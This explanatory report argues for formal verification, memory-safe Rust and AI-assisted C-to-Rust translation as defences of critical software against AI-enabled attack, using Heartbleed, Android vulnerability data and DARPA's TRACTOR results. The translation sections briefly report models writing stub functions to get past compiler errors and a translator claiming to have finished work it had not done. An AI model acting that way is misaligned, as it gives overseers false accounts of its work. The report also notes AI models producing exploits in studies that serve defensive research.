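# Formal verification as a defence of critical software against AI-enabled attack

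## Software flaws, AI-assisted attack and what a proof can guarantee

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program satisfies a specification, a precise statement in logic of what the program must or must not do. Strictly, the proof is about a mathematical model of the program, and it holds for every input that the theorem covers. Researchers have built tools for such proofs since the 1960s, but writing the proofs took so much work that people mostly used the method for research projects and a few small programs whose failure would be very damaging. In 2026 it has drawn new attention as a defence against AI systems that find and exploit flaws in the software that hospitals, power grids and payment systems depend on.

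A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability. The usual defence, find-and-patch, is to discover vulnerabilities one at a time, fix them and distribute the fixes. Heartbleed, a vulnerability that became public in April 2014, is a good example because it was serious but simple enough to follow byte by byte.

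### Heartbleed

When a browser connects to a website over HTTPS, a protocol called TLS encrypts the traffic. Many servers run TLS through OpenSSL, an open-source library written in C. *RFC 6520* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) defined a small addition to the TLS standard, the heartbeat, which lets one end of a connection check that the other end is still there. One end sends a message and the other sends its content back. The message has one byte for its type, two bytes that state the length of the content (the payload), the payload itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding.

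The receiver can therefore learn the payload's length either from the number the sender wrote or from the size of the message that arrived. OpenSSL's code used the sender's number without checking it against the message size. Suppose an attacker sends a four-byte payload but writes 65,535 in the length field. The server sets aside room for a reply of that size, copies the payload and whatever the program has stored far past the end of the message, and sends it all to the attacker. OpenSSL (2014) attributed the flaw to "a missing bounds check" that could reveal up to 64k of memory. The attacker could not choose which memory came back, but could repeat the request until it returned something useful, as CISA's alert *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)* warned. The memory could include passwords and the server's private key, with which an attacker could impersonate the site.

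The standard by Seggelmann and colleagues already forbade this behaviour, since it required receivers to silently discard any message whose stated payload length was too large. The repair took a few lines of code.

Installing the repair on the world's servers took longer. The faulty code had been in OpenSSL's releases for two years when Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently, within two weeks of each other. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that 24–55% of the HTTPS servers among the million most popular websites were vulnerable at first. In the network traffic they examined, they found no sign of attacks before the announcement, but attempts began less than 24 hours after it. The 500 most popular sites all had the patch within 48 hours. Elsewhere patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% of the HTTPS sites in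 the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later. Patching also did not protect a site whose private key had already been stolen; the site needed a new key and certificate. Of the sites that were still vulnerable 48 hours after disclosure, only 10% replaced their certificates in the following month, and 14% of those kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless.

Heartbleed was a well-known type of flaw, and people had been running tools against OpenSSL for years. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) explains why the tools missed it. Tools that scan source code for suspicious patterns could not follow OpenSSL's many layers of indirection. Typical test suites mostly check that valid messages get valid answers, and measures of how much code the tests exercise do not reveal a missing check. Fuzzing, which means testing a program with very many generated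 inputs to see whether it fails, can easily produce a message with a wrong length, but fuzzers usually checked for crashes, and reading too much memory seldom causes one. The remedy was to compile the program with AddressSanitizer, an option that halts it at an out-of-bounds access. A fuzzer used this way rediscovered Heartbleed in about six hours, as Hanno Böck reported in *Fix all the bugs*, and another fuzzer took five minutes.

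### A ladder of guarantees

What would have prevented Heartbleed, as opposed to finding it? There are several possible answers, and they differ in strength.

The most basic guarantee is memory safety, which means that a program reads and writes only memory it is entitled to use, and only while it is entitled to use it. C does not enforce this, but most other languages do, commonly by checking each access against the bounds of the object being accessed. If the heartbeat code had been written in such a language with the same check missing, trying to read past the message would have raised an error and perhaps stopped the program. The attacker could have caused an outage but would not have obtained the key. Wheeler considers losing availability instead of confidentiality a good trade in many cases.

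Memory safety does not stop every leak of this kind. Ted Unangst wrote a short program in Rust, a memory-safe language, that reuses one 256-byte buffer for successive messages. If the second sender transmits a short message but states a large length, the reply contains leftovers from the first sender's message. Rust's checks pass because every read stays inside the buffer. Arcieri, in *Would Rust have prevented Heartbleed?*, granted that Rust programmers would write code like this, but objected that it leaks one bounded buffer, whereas Heartbleed exposed the memory of the whole process. The same point came up on a security mailing list, where Wheeler (2014), in *Thoughts on Shellshock and beyond*, replied that memory-safe languages would definitely have countered Heartbleed itself. Both sides seem right, but about different bugs. Rust also lets programmers mark parts of a program as unsafe,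 and in those parts the compiler partly suspends its memory-safety checks.

Crash freedom is a stronger guarantee that no permitted input triggers any of a defined list of failures, such as memory errors. If the list also includes the errors that a safe language raises at run time, the outage counts as a failure too, and a developer has to prove that it cannot happen. The heartbeat code cannot be proved crash-free until someone adds the length comparison, so such a proof would have prevented both the leak and the outage. It would not have caught the problem in Unangst's program, which triggers none of the listed failures.

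A program is functionally correct if it does exactly what its full specification requires. The heartbeat standard provides most of a specification. The program must discard a message whose stated length is too large, and otherwise reply with "an exact copy of the payload". Code that meets this cannot put adjacent memory or an earlier visitor's message where the payload should be. The padding could still leak data. The standard requires random padding, but randomness is awkward to express as a property of a single reply. A simple specification would allow any padding of at least 16 bytes, including pieces of the private key.

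Closing that gap requires a security property of the whole system, such as confidentiality. A common definition of confidentiality compares two runs in which the attacker sends the same messages but the secrets differ. The attacker must see no difference between the runs except what the protocol reveals on purpose. Code that uses key bytes as padding violates this definition, and so does code with the Heartbleed bug.

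At this level the proof must cover everything that can reach the key, including the kernel, which is the core of the operating system and controls memory and hardware for all other programs. Some kernels manage access through capabilities, here meaning unforgeable tokens that each name an object and the operations the holder may perform on it. If the private key had been in a separate program, and the heartbeat code had held no capability for that program's memory, the over-read could not have copied the key. Secrets may still leak through side channels, such as timing, power use or shared hardware, rather than through the program's outputs. A confidentiality proof covers side channels only if its model includes them.

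### From code to a checked proof

Proving anything about a program requires a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each statement of a language, or each machine instruction, does. The official C standard is written in English and leaves the result of some operations undefined. For this reason, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* explains, the best one can usually do for existing code is to prove something about a mathematical representation of it. That representation may describe the source code that people write or the binary, the machine code that a compiler produces from the source and the processor runs. A proof about the source applies to the binary only if the compiler translates correctly.

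Next comes the specification. For a single function it often takes the form of a precondition, which the caller must ensure, and a postcondition, which the function then guarantees. Here is one for a function that copies *n* bytes from one region of memory to another:

```
copy(dst, src, n)

precondition:    0 ≤ n ≤ length(src)
                 n ≤ length(dst)
                 dst and src do not overlap

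postcondition:   dst[i] = src[i]  for every i with 0 ≤ i < n
                 no other byte of memory has changed
```

Suppose the function copies one byte at a time. After *k* steps, the first *k* bytes match. The next step reads `src[k]`, which is in bounds because *k* < *n* ≤ length(src), and writes `dst[k]`, which is in bounds for the same reason. When *k* reaches *n*, the postcondition holds. This is ordinary induction, and it proves the result for every *n* and every possible content of memory.

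Trying to verify the function that calls `copy` would have exposed Heartbleed. Let *R* be the number of bytes that arrived and *p* the payload length that the sender stated. Three bytes of the message are header and at least 16 are padding, so at most *R* − 19 bytes can be payload. Verifying the call therefore requires a proof that *p* ≤ *R* − 19. No such proof exists for the faulty code, because the inequality can be false, for example when *R* = 23 and *p* = 65,535. The repaired code discards the message if 3 + *p* + 16 > *R*, so *p* ≤ *R* − 19 holds on every path that reaches the copy. Wheeler observes that almost any specification would have exposed the flaw, even one that never mentioned secrets. In most proof systems for C, one can prove nothing about a program that might read out of bounds.

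Showing that no input fails is much stronger than showing that no tested input failed. A program that adds two 64-bit integers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, and Wheeler calculates that a 4 GHz processor would need about 1.35 × 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all. Real test campaigns therefore try only a sample of inputs, and they exercise some parts of the code much less than others. The AI developer Anthropic reported that its model Claude found a buffer overflow in OpenSC, on a line that existing fuzzers rarely reached because so many conditions had to hold first. The proof above covers every value of *p* and *R* because each symbol stands for all its values at once.

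A long proof can contain mistakes, so verifiers use a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces the idea to Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn created in 1967. Current systems built around a checker include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. The checker examines only the proof, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, thinks this is why proof writing suits language models so well, because if a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

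A proof still depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof's guarantee to hold: the specification, the machine model, the proof checker and the hardware. If the proof is about source code, the trusted base also includes the compiler. A proof checker cannot check whether the specification expresses what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress that a checked proof establishes only that the model meets its specification, and that now that proofs take less effort, the difficulty has moved to writing the model and the specification well.

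### The argument for proof over patching

The case for using formal verification against AI-enabled attack is that AI makes flaws easy to exploit, finding and patching them leaves some undiscovered and fixes others slowly, and proofs remove whole classes of them. The conclusion is that the software society most depends on should have proofs before attacks become easy everywhere.

Anthropic gave its models flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and asked for working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* adds that each trial started from a crash someone had already found, and that the tests left out Firefox's sandbox and other defences. It also reports that turning a known flaw in the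 Linux kernel into full control of a machine cost under $2,000 in computing. To support the argument, the premise that AI lowers the cost of exploitation needs evidence from defended systems and real intrusions, including the cost of a complete attack.

Heartbleed illustrates two complaints about relying on finding and patching bugs. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Nora Ammann (2026) argues that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders must also get the fix installed, and attackers can exploit the flaw until they do. Ammann directs a programme at the British research funder ARIA offering £20 million for AI-enabled verification. In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, the verification company Galois treats Mozilla's repair of 423 Firefox security bugs in a single month as cause for alarm, because attackers need only one that Mozilla missed.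 However, patching might be enough if AI-assisted searching could find all the serious flaws in a program. The relevant evidence is therefore whether new flaws become scarcer as defenders search, and how quickly fixes reach the machines that need them.

The heartbeat derivation shows how a proof can exclude one class of flaw from one function. Judging whether such proofs protect software on a larger scale requires examining which attacks verified software has withstood in use and how attackers have got around the proofs, for instance through a mistaken specification.

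The argument also assumes that people can afford the proofs and will install the verified software, a premise the short version leaves out. The standard example of the work involved is the seL4 kernel, whose proof Kleppmann puts at 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. On adoption, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS that took ten years to develop and has far fewer users than OpenSSL. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) contends that language models have removed the cost barrier, based on security proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Testing the premise requires knowing what AI-written proofs cost for existing programs, what they establish, and how much of the resulting software people deploy. Because the conclusion includes the word "before",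 testing it also requires comparing how fast cheap attacks spread with how fast verified replacements reach the systems that matter most.

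## How memory-safe languages prevent vulnerabilities, and the evidence

Heartbleed was an out-of-bounds read, one of a few types of memory error that cause a large share of the serious vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. In memory-safe languages, the compiler and run-time checks prevent these errors without requiring the programmer to write a proof.

### Three memory errors

An out-of-bounds write is usually worse than an out-of-bounds read like Heartbleed's, because an attacker may be able to overwrite data next to the object in memory, such as the address of the code the program will run next.

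A use after free occurs when a program uses a pointer to memory it has already given back. A C program asks for a block of memory and later returns it by calling `free`, after which the system may hand the same block to another part of the program. If the program then follows an old pointer to the block, it treats the new contents as the old object. An attacker who can choose those contents, for instance by sending a message that is stored in the reused block, may be able to take control of the program.

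A data race occurs when two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. One thread can then read the other's half-finished update and follow an invalid pointer.

Most memory-safe languages prevent out-of-bounds accesses by checking bounds at run time, which would have stopped Heartbleed's leak. Languages such as Java, Python and Go use garbage collection to prevent use after free. The programmer never frees anything, and a collector reclaims an object only when the program can no longer reach it. Garbage collection takes memory and processor time at moments the programmer does not fully control, which is one reason kernels and firmware stayed in C. It also does not prevent data races on its own.

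Rust keeps the run-time bounds checks, but its compiler handles the other two errors through rules about ownership and borrowing. Every value has exactly one owner, normally a variable, and the compiler inserts code to free the value when the owner goes out of scope. Passing the value to a function moves ownership there, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. Code can also borrow a value through a reference, without owning it. At any time, a value may have either many read-only references or a single writable one, and no reference may outlast the value. Two threads therefore cannot both hold writable references to the same data. If both need to write to it, they must use a type such as a lock, which lets only one of them write at a time.

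### A use after free in C and in Rust

This C fragment stores a number, keeps a second pointer to it, frees the memory and then reads through the second pointer:

```c
int *session = malloc(sizeof *session);
*session = 41;
int *current = session;
free(session);
printf("%d\n", *current);    /* use after free */
```

C permits every line of this example because `session` and `current` are both pointers to integers, and their types don't specify which of them is responsible for the memory or whether the memory is still allocated. A modern compiler may warn about an example this short, but it usually won't if the call to `free` is in a different file.

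Here is the same program in Rust:

```rust
let session = Box::new(41);
let current: &i32 = &session;
drop(session);               // the compiler stops here
println!("{}", current);
```

The first line allocates memory for the number and makes `session` its owner. The second borrows the number, and the compiler determines that this borrow must last until the final line, where the program last uses `current`. On the third line, `drop` takes ownership of its argument and frees it. That would move the value during the borrow, so the compiler reports that it cannot move out of `session` and produces no program. Swapping the last two lines ends the borrow before the call to `drop`, and the code compiles.

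This works across a large program because a Rust function's signature shows whether it takes ownership of an object or only borrows it. If the function takes ownership, the caller cannot use the object afterwards, and if it takes a reference, the function cannot free the object (daroc, 2025, *Provenance is a hard problem, so I'm probably missing something here*). A C function that accepts a pointer might free the object or leave that to the caller, and its signature does not show which.

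The rules also exclude some correct programs. Oxide (2026), a computer company that writes its systems software in Rust, traces this to a theorem of computability: no algorithm that always finishes can accept every program free of undefined behaviour and reject all the others. Rust's designers chose to reject some correct programs rather than accept some that have undefined behaviour. A programmer who knows that a rejected operation is sound can put it in a block marked `unsafe` and take responsibility for it.

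### Where the 70% figure comes from

Advocates of memory-safe languages often say that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory-safety flaws. The number has two main origins, and they counted different things.

Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reports that memory corruption in C and C++ code caused most of the vulnerabilities that the company had fixed and given a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It draws on Microsoft's records of every vulnerability reported in its products since 2004, and its source was a talk by Matt Miller of Microsoft. Slides from a later version of the talk, Microsoft (2020), group the CVEs by patch year from 2006 to 2019 and put the memory-safety share at about 70%.

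*Memory safety*, from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, analysed 912 bugs of high or critical severity since 2015 that affected the Stable channel, the version most people run. Around 70% were memory-safety problems, and half of those were use-after-free bugs.

Both figures describe known flaws in very large C and C++ codebases. They do not cover web applications written in other languages or measure which flaws attackers used. Miller's slides also list shares for other products, from about 60% of high-severity vulnerabilities in Chrome to about 90% of those in Android. Google's own figures are 70% for Chrome and 76% for Android in 2019, so the share depends a good deal on who is counting and what they count.

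Known flaws may also be a biased sample. Fuzzers are good at finding memory errors because these can crash a program, whereas logic bugs seldom trigger the signals that automated tools check for, as Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out. Memory-safety flaws could therefore make up less than 70% of all vulnerabilities, found and unfound. However, Google (2024) considers memory-safety flaws more severe on average than others and more likely to attract attackers.

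### The Android figures

Android is the best-documented case of a large system changing languages. In November 2025, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that memory-safety flaws had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. Google put the share at 76% in 2019 and 24% in 2024. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, so the smaller share does not merely reflect an increase in other kinds of flaw. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities for 2019 and fewer than 50 for 2024. Google projected 36 for 2024 from the 27 it had by September.

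Vander Stoep also compares the density of flaws in Rust with that in C and C++. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, against about 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++. Three years earlier, Google (2022) had found none in about 1.5 million lines of Rust.

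The same publication also reports that Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in code review. Developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the developers worked in both languages, but they were not writing the same features in each.

### How much of the decline is due to Rust

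Chance alone cannot explain the ratio, even though it rests on a single flaw. When one event has occurred, the usual 95% upper limit on the expected number is about 5.6. That would be 1.1 flaws per million lines, still some 900 times below the C and C++ figure. Differences between the two bodies of code are a more serious concern.

One difference is age. Google found that vulnerabilities decay roughly exponentially as people discover and fix them, so that after *t* years the fraction left is

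$$e^{-t/\lambda}$$

where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. With a λ of 2.5 years, code that is five years old has *e*² ≈ 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The longer lifetimes in a 2022 academic study of open-source projects give a factor of 3.4. Android's Rust is mostly young, so by this reasoning it should have more flaws than the old C++ around it, and it has far fewer.

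Being new does make Rust code look safer in another way, because people have had less time to find its flaws. At the rate the same formula gives for C and C++, they would have found a third of the flaws after one year and 70% after three. Correcting for this might double or triple the Rust density.

People may also have searched the Rust code less thoroughly, and the density figures do not adjust for effort. But even if searchers had missed 99 of every 100 flaws in the Rust code, its density would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the C and C++ figure, which itself excludes undiscovered flaws. A more serious weakness is that the comparison sets recent Rust against historical C and C++. C++ written in the same years, with today's tools, would probably have a density below 1,000 per million lines.

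Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, so the falling counts need a separate explanation. Google simulated a codebase that doubles every six years and moves its new code to safe languages over ten years. Vulnerabilities dropped sharply by the end, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown, because that code was getting older. The decay formula, a cruder model, predicts that 223 flaws a year would fall to about 30 after five years if no new ones were added, close to the 36 that Google projected for 2024. The match is partly luck, because Android kept adding C++ and Google was also hardening its existing code, which it thinks may explain why the real decline was larger than the simulated one. Still, most of the fall in the counts could have come from writing less new C and C++, whatever replaced it. Only the density figures show that Rust did not introduce a comparable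 number of new flaws.

The decay rates date from when people and fuzzers searched for flaws, and the flaws they missed are still in the old code for AI systems to find. Android's November 2026 update fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities of all kinds (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). A burst of discoveries in old C++ could raise the memory-safety share of vulnerabilities again even if Rust had not failed. Owners of such code would have to translate it or use hardware and compilers that make C safer.

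### Vulnerabilities in Rust code

Vander Stoep estimates that about 4% of Android's Rust code is inside `unsafe` blocks. CVE-2025-48530, a near-miss, was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. Android's memory allocator would have made the bug unexploitable. The allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages that no code may touch, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silent corruption. Not every Android device uses this allocator.

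The first CVE for Rust code in the Linux kernel followed in December 2025. It concerned Binder, the driver through which Android's processes communicate. An `unsafe` line removed an item from a linked list, and the programmer's comment justified this by stating that the item was either in that list or in none. NVD's *CVE-2025-68260 Detail* explains that the item could instead be in a temporary list. Another function took the lock, moved all the items there, released the lock and then walked through the temporary list. If a second thread removed an item during that walk, both threads changed the same links at once and corrupted them.

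It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* reported that the flaw in the kernel's Rust code could not give attackers control, and that the kernel's maintainers announced it alongside more than 150 vulnerabilities in C code. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10, with high impact on confidentiality and integrity. NVD documents a crash and no working exploit, but OSV's assessment seems more prudent because attackers usually start from corrupted pointers in a kernel. The comparison with the C vulnerabilities also means little, because the kernel contains much more C than Rust.

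In 2026 Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI system to search for bugs in Rust's standard library, which nearly every Rust program relies on and which contains much unsafe code beneath its safe functions. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports several memory-safety bugs, including some that a program written wholly in safe Rust could trigger. In each, the unsafe code wrongly relied on other code not panicking (Rust's term for stopping on an error), on a user's implementation of some operation being correct, or on the underlying system behaving as expected.

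Other code also commonly makes the mistake of assuming that a call will not panic. Suppose one element's clean-up code panics while a container is destroying its elements. If the container has not yet recorded which elements are gone, a later clean-up destroys them again. RustSec's *Advisories with keyword 'memory-safety'* lists several such flaws from September 2026 alone, in libraries such as skiplist and ringbuf.

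To look for bugs in the Rust compiler, Anthropic asked Claude to prove that safe Rust code is type-safe, and treated each place where the proof failed as a possible bug. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this produced several dozen issues. One is a five-line safe Rust program that reads freed memory. It takes a reference to an element of a two-dimensional array, but the expression that computes the element's second index destroys the inner array, and the compiler does not detect that this invalidates the reference. The bug dates from April 2019 and was still open on 3 December 2026. Another hole became public in October, when jsnell showed in *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment* how to put a short-lived reference into a field declared to hold only long-lived data.

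These compiler bugs are less alarming than they sound. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) reports that the Rust project considers the October bug 11 years old and exploitable only through deliberately malicious code. An attacker who can only send input to a program cannot write its source code. The bugs matter more to anyone who compiles code from strangers and relies on the absence of `unsafe` to keep it harmless.

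CVE counts for Rust and C are hard to compare because the two communities treat potential memory-safety flaws differently. The Rust community considers a library faulty if any safe program could misuse it to corrupt memory, even if no existing program does so. In C, the caller is normally blamed for such misuse. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, warns that people who compare the totals directly overlook this difference. *Rusted Types* (Zhuang, Meng and Lyu, 2026) reported 54 previously unknown bugs in the 1,000 most popular Rust packages, 13 of which were added to the RustSec database.

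Rust programs that call C libraries are also exposed to those libraries' memory errors, because the Rust compiler cannot check what C code does with a pointer.

Memory safety does not prevent logic errors. In April 2026 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, disclosed 44 CVEs in uutils, a Rust rewrite of the basic command-line tools. The Rust site corrode analyses one of them, in the tool that installs files. The tool deleted the old file at a given path and then created the new one at the same path. Between the two steps, an attacker with write access to a parent directory could replace part of the path with a link, and the privileged tool would then write to a location the attacker chose, without making any invalid memory access.

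A check that stops an attack may also stop the service. *rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026) ran AI agents on popular Rust packages and on larger programs that use them. The 63 findings confirmed by a working demonstration included panics that untrusted input could trigger, inputs that took excessive time to process, and integers truncated before they reached unsafe code. A restart may be good enough for a web page, but an attacker who can trigger the same panic after every restart can do harm simply by keeping a hospital system or a power grid out of service.

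Rust's compiler does not prove that a program will never panic and crash. *Kani* (Zech, 2026) presents a tool that can prove this for Rust functions, and can also prove that their unsafe operations are sound. Given a specification, it can prove that a function meets it. The tool found six previously unknown bugs in trials on industrial projects. A campaign to verify Rust's standard library now runs more than 16,000 of the tool's checks on every code change.

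## Translating C code into Rust with AI

Rust's guarantees don't protect the C and C++ code that already runs most systems, and rewriting that code by hand is expensive. Wallach's *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. AI systems can now translate code for a few cents to a few tens of cents a line in computing costs, but it is harder to show that the new program still does what the old one did.

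### What C leaves out

This C function adds up an array of integers:

```c
int sum(const int *a, size_t n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        total += a[i];
    return total;
}
```

From the first line, the compiler can determine only that `a` points to an integer and `n` is a number. A programmer would guess that `a` is the start of an array and `n` is its length. Code elsewhere in the program determines what frees the array and how long it stays allocated.

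A literal translation keeps the pointer:

```rust
pub unsafe extern "C" fn sum(a: *const i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    let mut total: i32 = 0;
    let mut i: usize = 0;
    while i < n {
        total += *a.add(i);
        i += 1;
    }
    total
}
```

This is Rust in name only. If a caller passes too large an `n`, the function reads past the end of the array, as OpenSSL did in Heartbleed. A Rust programmer would write this instead:

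```rust
pub fn sum(a: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    let mut total = 0;
    for x in a {
        total += *x;
    }
    total
}
```

The type `&[i32]` is a slice, a reference that holds both an address and a length, so the function no longer needs a separate `n`. The `&` marks a borrow, so the compiler makes sure the array outlives the call. To sum the first `p` elements, a caller must write `sum(&msg[..p])`, which stops the program if `p` is greater than the length of `msg`.

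To get from the second version to the third, a translator must establish that `n` never exceeds the array's length and that nothing writes to the array during the call. That information is in the callers, which all have to change too. Any caller still in C needs an unsafe wrapper that rebuilds the slice from a pointer and a length. This wrapper is easy to get wrong. For example, the C function works with a null pointer and a length of zero, but Rust forbids making even an empty slice from a null pointer.

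The three versions may also disagree when the total is too large for an `int`. C leaves the result undefined, whereas Rust normally stops the program in a debug build and wraps the total around to a negative number in a release build. *Humanity is stained by the sins of C*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, argues that there is no general answer to which behaviour is the correct translation. A C program specifies many details its programmer never cared about, and a translator that preserves them all will produce unsafe Rust. For example, a C loop counter is a variable with an address. Rust's `for` loop can replace the C loop unless the C loop passes that address to another function.

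Sometimes the owner does not want the translation to keep the old behaviour. Wallach describes a C program that copies a password attempt into an eight-byte buffer, where a long attempt overwrites the flag that records success. Google's Gemini translated it into safe Rust without the flaw. A translation should therefore match the original on inputs for which C defines the result, and someone has to decide what the Rust program does with other inputs.

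### From transpilers to checked translations

C2Rust, a tool from Immunant, translates by fixed rules. It can convert whole programs predictably, but its output resembles the literal version of `sum`, with unsafe code wherever the C used pointers. In Wallach's example, a three-line C program that prints a greeting becomes more than thirty lines of Rust.

Language models can guess what the programmer meant, so they are better at recognising when a C pointer should become a Rust slice. Because they also make mistakes, current systems run them in a loop in which the model writes Rust, the compiler reports errors, and the model tries again. In *CRUST-Bench*, a set of translation tasks from 2025, OpenAI's model o1 solved 15% on its own and 37% with feedback from the compiler and tests. The most common errors were type mismatches and violations of the ownership rules.

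A Rust translation that compiles may still be wrong. For example, a model can avoid compiler errors by writing a stub, a function that has the right signature but no working body. Developers usually check for such failures by running the original program's tests on the translation, but many old C programs have poor tests.

Differential fuzzing feeds the same generated inputs to the C program and its Rust translation and looks for differences in behaviour, so it doesn't need expected answers. Google's security team used it when rewriting giflib, a C library that reads GIF images. The rewrite kept the library's speed, but InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the translation still needed human oversight. Runtime Verification applied the method to parsing code from the Linux kernel, which counts items in one pass to decide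 how much memory to allocate and writes them in another. A known vulnerability came from a mismatch between the two passes, so the company kept both in the C version it tested. A simpler test set-up that supplied a large enough buffer could not have triggered the flaw.

Only a proof that the C and Rust programs are equivalent would cover every input. Such a proof needs a formal semantics for both languages, and *To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* points out that existing models of Rust are much simpler than the real language.

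### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the Translating All C to Rust (TRACTOR) programme in July 2024 (DARPA, 2024). Work began in June 2025, with Wallach as programme manager. The programme aims to translate C automatically into Rust of the quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would produce. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the results and publishes the benchmarks. Wallach describes six teams whose approaches range from mostly machine learning to mostly programming-language theory. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that one team, from the universities of Wisconsin–Madison, California at Berkeley, Edinburgh and Illinois, has a $5 million award.

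Galois works with Immunant, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Pennsylvania. According to Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, CRISP rewrites the program in small steps, using language models for some steps and conventional program analysis to guide and check them. CLEAR then compares the C and the Rust in LLVM, an intermediate language into which compilers translate both. LLVM has a formal semantics, so CLEAR can avoid the problem of Rust's missing one. Galois calls CLEAR both a testing tool and formal verification, but it works by cross-checking execution traces. Unless it also covers runs that nobody executed, its guarantee is closer to a test's than to a proof's.

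Intel's IDEAS gives the language model very little freedom. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes a design in which ordinary software sorts the C program's functions and data structures so that each comes after those it depends on. For each one, the software gathers the relevant Rust translated so far and examples of C code that will use the new piece. The model translates just that piece, and a setting in each module makes the compiler reject any unsafe code. IDEAS then puts the piece back into the C program behind a compatible wrapper and tests the hybrid program. If the tests fail, the model starts that piece over. Once everything is in Rust, the wrappers, which contain unsafe code, can be removed.

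The examples of later use supply information that the C definition lacks. One data structure in Intel's trials had a `hash_table` field of type `void *`, which can point to data of any type. Only a function that used the field showed what it pointed to. When given that function, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right Rust type in all ten attempts.

### Success rates so far

Intel tested IDEAS on 80 C projects selected by the Lincoln Laboratory team, each with 150 to 3,000 lines and some feature that makes memory safety difficult. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 73 translations passed all their tests without test feedback, and 75 did with it. With GPT-5.4, 63 passed without feedback and 70 with it. Some projects had only one test. The figures without feedback are the better measure, because the model could not tailor its code to the test results.

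Arvinte and Cornelius also had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 libraries from the same set. The tests covered a median of 91% of branches, cost a median of $4.20 per library, and guided translations as well as the experts' tests did. This is promising for old code with no tests, though none of the projects had more than 3,500 lines.

To see what happens without tests, Intel translated a command-line program built on libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. IDEAS turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe blocks, for roughly $2,500. The code compiled and the help command worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed. One cause was that the program compared two addresses instead of their contents, which is memory-safe in Rust but gave the wrong answer every time. The model had also left several file operations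 as stubs. A developer using an AI assistant fixed these problems in eight hours for $6.50, after which `git blame` gave identical output on Git's own repository. This result does not show that the program's other commands work correctly.

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen et al., 2026) measured this gap more directly. Its system, Reboot, translates interpreters, which run code written in another language and so often handle untrusted input. Reboot first strips features from the C program until almost nothing is left. The smallest version of mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, can only print fixed text. Reboot translates this smallest version, then restores the features one by one, testing a complete program each time. Separate agents check the translation because the translator sometimes reports that it has finished when it has not.

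Reboot translated six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines into safe Rust. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780 and needed at most 11 short interventions by a person. All six passed every test available to Reboot, but 62–92% of the tests withheld from it. Passing all the tests that guided a translation is therefore weak evidence that it is equivalent to the original, even when those tests cover most of the code, as these did.

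The security results were better. Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs before translating it, and the Rust version contained none of the memory errors among them. Most of the translated programs ran about 1.3 to 1.5 times slower than the C originals.

### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

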